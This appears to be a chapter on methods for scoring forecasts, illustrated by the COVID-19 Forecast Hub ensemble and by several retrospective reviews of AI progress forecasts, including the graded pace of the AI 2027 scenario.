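The simplest test compares the combined forecast's error with each member's. Averaging cancels errors only when some forecasts are too high and others too low. Suppose three members forecast benchmark scores of 70%, 80% and 95%, which average 81.7%. If the result is 84%, the members miss by 14, 4 and 11 points, but their average misses by only 2.3. If the result is 98%, all three forecasts are too low. They miss by 28, 18 and 3 points, and their average misses by 16.3, the same as the members' mean error.

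*Coverage* is the share of results that fall inside the stated intervals. About 18 out of twenty 90% intervals should contain the result. Coverage can reveal overconfidence even before the answer is known. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for 90% intervals on how well AI would rank in a programming contest. Their intervals were so narrow that at most half could contain the result, whatever it turned out to be.

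Coverage is also easy to game. A forecaster can get perfect coverage for 90% intervals by making nine absurdly wide and one absurdly narrow. The *interval score* prevents this by adding the interval's width to a penalty for missing. If the interval should contain the result with probability 1 − α, the penalty for a miss is 2/α times the distance from the result to the nearer end of the interval. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, give the example of a 50% interval from 40 to 60 and a result of 30. The score is 20 + 4 × 10 = 60. Lower scores are better, and an interval from 25 to 75 would have scored 50.

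A *rank histogram* counts how many results fall in each position among the members' ordered forecasts. Four members give five possible positions, and each should get about a fifth of the results if the members represent the uncertainty well. The table shows three invented records of 20 results each.

| Below all four | Between lowest two | In the middle | Between highest two | Above all four | Likely problem |
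|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 | Members too close together |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 1 | Members too far apart |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 12 | Forecasts too low |

The first pattern can also come from forecasts that are too low in some periods and too high in others.

A score is *proper* if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The Brier score, where lower is better, is proper. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. If the score were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, the same person would expect 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, and so would do better by exaggerating.

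The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) extends the Brier score to dates and quantities:

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − H(x)]² dx,

where F(x) is the forecast probability that the result is at most x, and H(x) is 0 below the actual result and 1 from there upwards. For a set of equally weighted forecasts, this equals their average distance from the result minus half the average distance between two forecasts drawn at random, with repeats allowed. If three members name 2028, 2030 and 2032 and the milestone arrives in 2029, the CRPS is 1.67 − 0.89 = 0.78 years. A single forecast of 2030 would score 1 year. If the milestone arrived in 2030, the single forecast would score 0 and the ensemble 0.44.

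Forecasters can start to calculate the CRPS of a milestone date before the milestone arrives, because every year without it adds to the score of anyone who expected it by then. In the invented example from earlier, model A's date is around 2028 and model B's is around 2034. If the milestone hasn't arrived by the start of 2030, A has built up a penalty of 1.28 years and B less than 0.01. Until the milestone arrives, the score tests only whether the forecasts were too early.

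### Ten questions that are nearly one

A long list of questions can provide very little evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% intervals for ten benchmark scores and misses all ten. If the intervals were well calibrated and the questions were independent, the chance of this would be about one in ten million, so the forecaster's method would clearly be at fault. But the chance would be 20% for well-calibrated intervals if all ten results depended on one event, such as whether a new training method worked.

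The formula for the effective number of models also applies to questions. Ten questions whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent questions. AI benchmarks could easily be this closely related, because a system that improves at programming usually improves at mathematics and computer use as well.

### Weekly forecasts of COVID-19 deaths

The best record of an ensemble's performance comes from epidemiology. In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts every week and combined them into an ensemble. By May 2022 the hub had forecasts from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

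Cramer and colleagues scored 28 models on their forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks, up to October 2021. The 28 included the Hub's own ensemble and its baseline, which predicted the same number of deaths as in the latest week. The main measure was the weighted interval score, which combines interval scores at many levels and approximates the CRPS. The table shows each model's score relative to the baseline, for forecasts one to four weeks ahead in the 50 states.

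| Model | Relative error | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage of 50% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.61 | 90% | 53% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 93% | 56% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 86% | 47% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% | 51% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 31% | 9% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 87% | 46% |

The ensemble came first, but its lead over the best single model was small. Its main strength was consistency. It was the only model to beat the baseline in every location and the only one to rank in the top half for more than three quarters of its forecasts. However, it made the single best forecast less often than any other model. Nobody could have known in April 2020 which of the other models would come close to it. The model in the last row had respectable coverage but by far the largest error, so coverage alone isn't enough to judge a model.

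To build the ensemble, the Hub at first averaged the members' values at each quantile, weighting them equally. From late July 2020 it took the median instead. The Hub's team also tried more complex methods, which were slightly more accurate on average but less consistent.

The ensemble did worst when deaths were changing rapidly, which is also when forecasts mattered most. The models then generally forecast too few deaths as deaths rose and too many as they fell. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the actual number of deaths less than 80% of the time. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained it at least 95% of the time, but only because they were very wide. In early December 2020, the worst week for the ensemble's four-week forecasts, 15 of 26 other models beat it.

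A shared assumption may explain part of this. Only seven of the 28 models included an explicit assumption that social distancing and similar behaviour would change during the forecast period. If most models in an ensemble are built on the assumption that current behaviour will continue, the median forecast will reflect it. Cramer and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also warn against judging models only on turning points, because that rewards models that constantly predict dramatic change.

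The study covers 556,050 predictions, but one national wave affects most states at once, and the evaluation period contained only a few waves. With so few waves, the ensemble's lead of 0.02 over its best member is not convincing, though its advantage over a typical member is.

AI forecasters also look much further ahead. In the Hub's data, errors were about 76% larger at four weeks than at one. For the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead in every state, errors at 20 weeks were roughly three to four times as large as at one week, mostly because the models did not allow enough for deaths to rise.

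### What 421 people expected of 2025

No AI ensemble has a record like this, but a few sets of forecasts can now be scored. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress to the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, though usually no more than five years, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
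|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top US problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

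The median forecast was off by an average of 10 points on the four benchmarks with percentage scores. A no-change baseline like the Hub's would have been off by 30. That baseline is easy to beat because record scores never fall, but the forecasts were clearly informative.

On SWE-bench Verified, people expected fast progress because the benchmark suits reasoning models and developers work hard to do well on it. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were sound and is slightly puzzled that the result was not closer to 90%. On Cybench, some people thought developers would avoid reporting high scores that might draw attention to their models' hacking ability, and others judged the benchmark hard without extrapolating the trend in its scores. The statistical forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues, 87% for SWE-bench Verified and 66% for Cybench, missed in the same direction as the survey both times, so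 averaging them with the survey forecasts would have helped very little.

The revenue forecast was the worst of the large misses. The survey's starting value was partly out of date, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Revenue then grew almost fivefold, but many people had expected it to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting value.

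The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for autonomy. All three ratings rose, so the average Brier score is

(0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) / 3 = 0.26,

slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Three related questions about one company can't show much about the crowd's skill, but they do show that good benchmark forecasts don't guarantee good forecasts of risk.

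### Eighteen months of underestimates

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared several groups' forecasts with what happened in the 18 months up to October 2026. Todd judged that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

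| Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054 | September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most forecasters | 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
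| Most forecasters | AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Company leaders | Various advances within six months | Six to 18 months |

The mathematics forecast was wrong by almost three decades. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate, since most people correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

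The ranking of the groups is less certain than the overall direction, because the groups mostly answered different questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked three groups about the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, the superforecasters' median was slightly above the experts'. Todd's verdict on company leaders also seems generous, since an advance promised in six months that arrives in 18 has taken three times as long.

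A review done before the forecasts' deadline also finds the underestimates first. Several of the forecasts were for the end of 2026. If the score has already reached 94% in September, the forecast of 32% was clearly too low, but a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies, which may prove too high, was still open. Epoch AI's review avoids this problem because all its questions had closed. Five of the seven medians in its table were too low, though two of those were almost exactly right.

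### Pooling forecasts that err in the same direction

If every group's forecast is too low, no weighted average of them can be high enough. The three groups' medians for the time horizon ranged from 3 to 3.5 hours, so any weighted average would fall in that range. A mixture of the forecasts gives some probability to longer horizons, but only the weighted average of the probabilities that the individual forecasts give.

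One remedy is to include people who tend to err in the other direction. If one group's forecast for a milestone is a year too late and another's is eight months too early, their average is only two months late. Company leaders could play this role, but they have a commercial interest in sounding optimistic, and a few of them are enough to make the whole ensemble too optimistic.

Another remedy is to move every forecast towards faster progress by the size of past errors. This is risky because the errors share a cause, so a dozen of them are closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to its older pace, and Todd often forecast something halfway between. The faster trend continued, so almost all of these forecasts were too low.

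Older records also give little support for a permanent correction. According to Gizmodo, experts in 2022 expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and AI systems reached that standard in 2025. But Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 review of 64 Metaculus questions about AI that found weak, inconclusive signs of the opposite bias, towards expecting faster progress than occurred.

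Keeping the rival trends separate would be better. Leading ECI scores rose by about 6 points a year on the older trend and 14 on the newer one. Over 18 months that is 9 or 21 points, and a forecast of 15, their average, would be wrong by 6 points whichever trend held. A mixture with a peak at each value would have shown the uncertainty, and each new result would have shifted weight towards the correct trend. Todd's forecasts improved after the end of 2025 for much the same reason, once it was clear that the faster trend had lasted.

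### Grading a whole scenario by its pace

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the coming years as a story with dated figures for benchmarks, revenue, computing power and many other quantities, so it can be graded as events unfold. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, 2026) gives each quantity a pace, where 100% means it is progressing exactly as fast as in the scenario.

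The pace can then be used to adjust the rest of the schedule. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the February 2026 estimate, this period would run from month 32 to month 51, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and adjusting for that moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

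The figure of 65% depends heavily on what goes into it.

| What is graded | Pace in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Average over categories of prediction | 58–66% |
| Average over the 15 individual predictions | 75% (mean) or 84% (median) |
| 80% time horizon, compared with a central run of the original model | 104% |
| 80% time horizon, compared with the curve first published, which contained an error | 66% |
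| Leading company's revenue and valuation together | 80% |
| Valuation alone | 44% |
| Speed-up of AI research from AI's help | 17% |

Averaging the individual predictions gives a higher figure, 75%, because seven of the 15 are about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average the categories because they are more confident about how much computing power companies will have than about what it will achieve. Their reason is sensible, but someone who thought computing power mattered most could defend 75% just as well.

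A critic on the blog Second Thoughts called the 17% figure the most important part of the forecast and read it as a sign that AI was helping research far less than predicted. Kokotajlo replied that the speed-up had grown about as fast as expected, but from a lower starting point than originally estimated. In an invented example, the scenario has the speed-up rising from 1.2 to 1.5, but it actually rises from 1.05 to 1.25. It has then covered 0.05 of the expected 0.3 rise, or 17%, if measured from the assumed start, but 0.2, or 67%, if measured from the true start.

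By July the estimate had risen to about 75%, and the August range was 70 to 90%. Some of that rise may not reflect faster progress, because the group had also dropped some older predictions, including one for SWE-bench Verified that had been far behind. The scenario had the score on that benchmark rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. The scenario's final year would start in October 2027 at 70% and in March 2027 at 90%.

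*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that the scenario greatly overestimates the length of research task that AI can complete inside companies, so the scenario would score much lower against real work than against METR's tasks.

When the scenario's authors published it, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median forecasts were later. They thought events would probably move more slowly than the scenario, so a pace below 100% doesn't mean that their forecasts were too early.

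Grading a scenario gives forecasters feedback years before a milestone date could, and it can show whether events are running behind the forecast or departing from it. If every measure were at 75% of the predicted pace, the story might be right but slow. But some parts are ahead and others have gone differently. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. It gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months, while Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real lead at the end of 2025 at no more than two months. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects into one national effort, which had not happened by August 2026. Grading a date alone would have revealed none of these differences, even though one of them, the closer race, could affect how much care companies take.

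The grades are weaker evidence for or against the scenario's central claim, that progress will accelerate sharply once AI takes over coding. One reader on Second Thoughts objected that the scenario is two stories, a fairly ordinary one up to early 2027 and a sudden leap afterwards, and that accurate predictions in the first do not support the second. The blog's author likewise thought that people who expect an explosion and people who expect slow, complicated change would make similar predictions until very strong AI arrives. Lifland disagreed and expected useful evidence before then, but worried that people would not change their minds without unmistakable evidence. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic in November is the first substantial evidence from before that point, and on that measure progress was ahead of the scenario.
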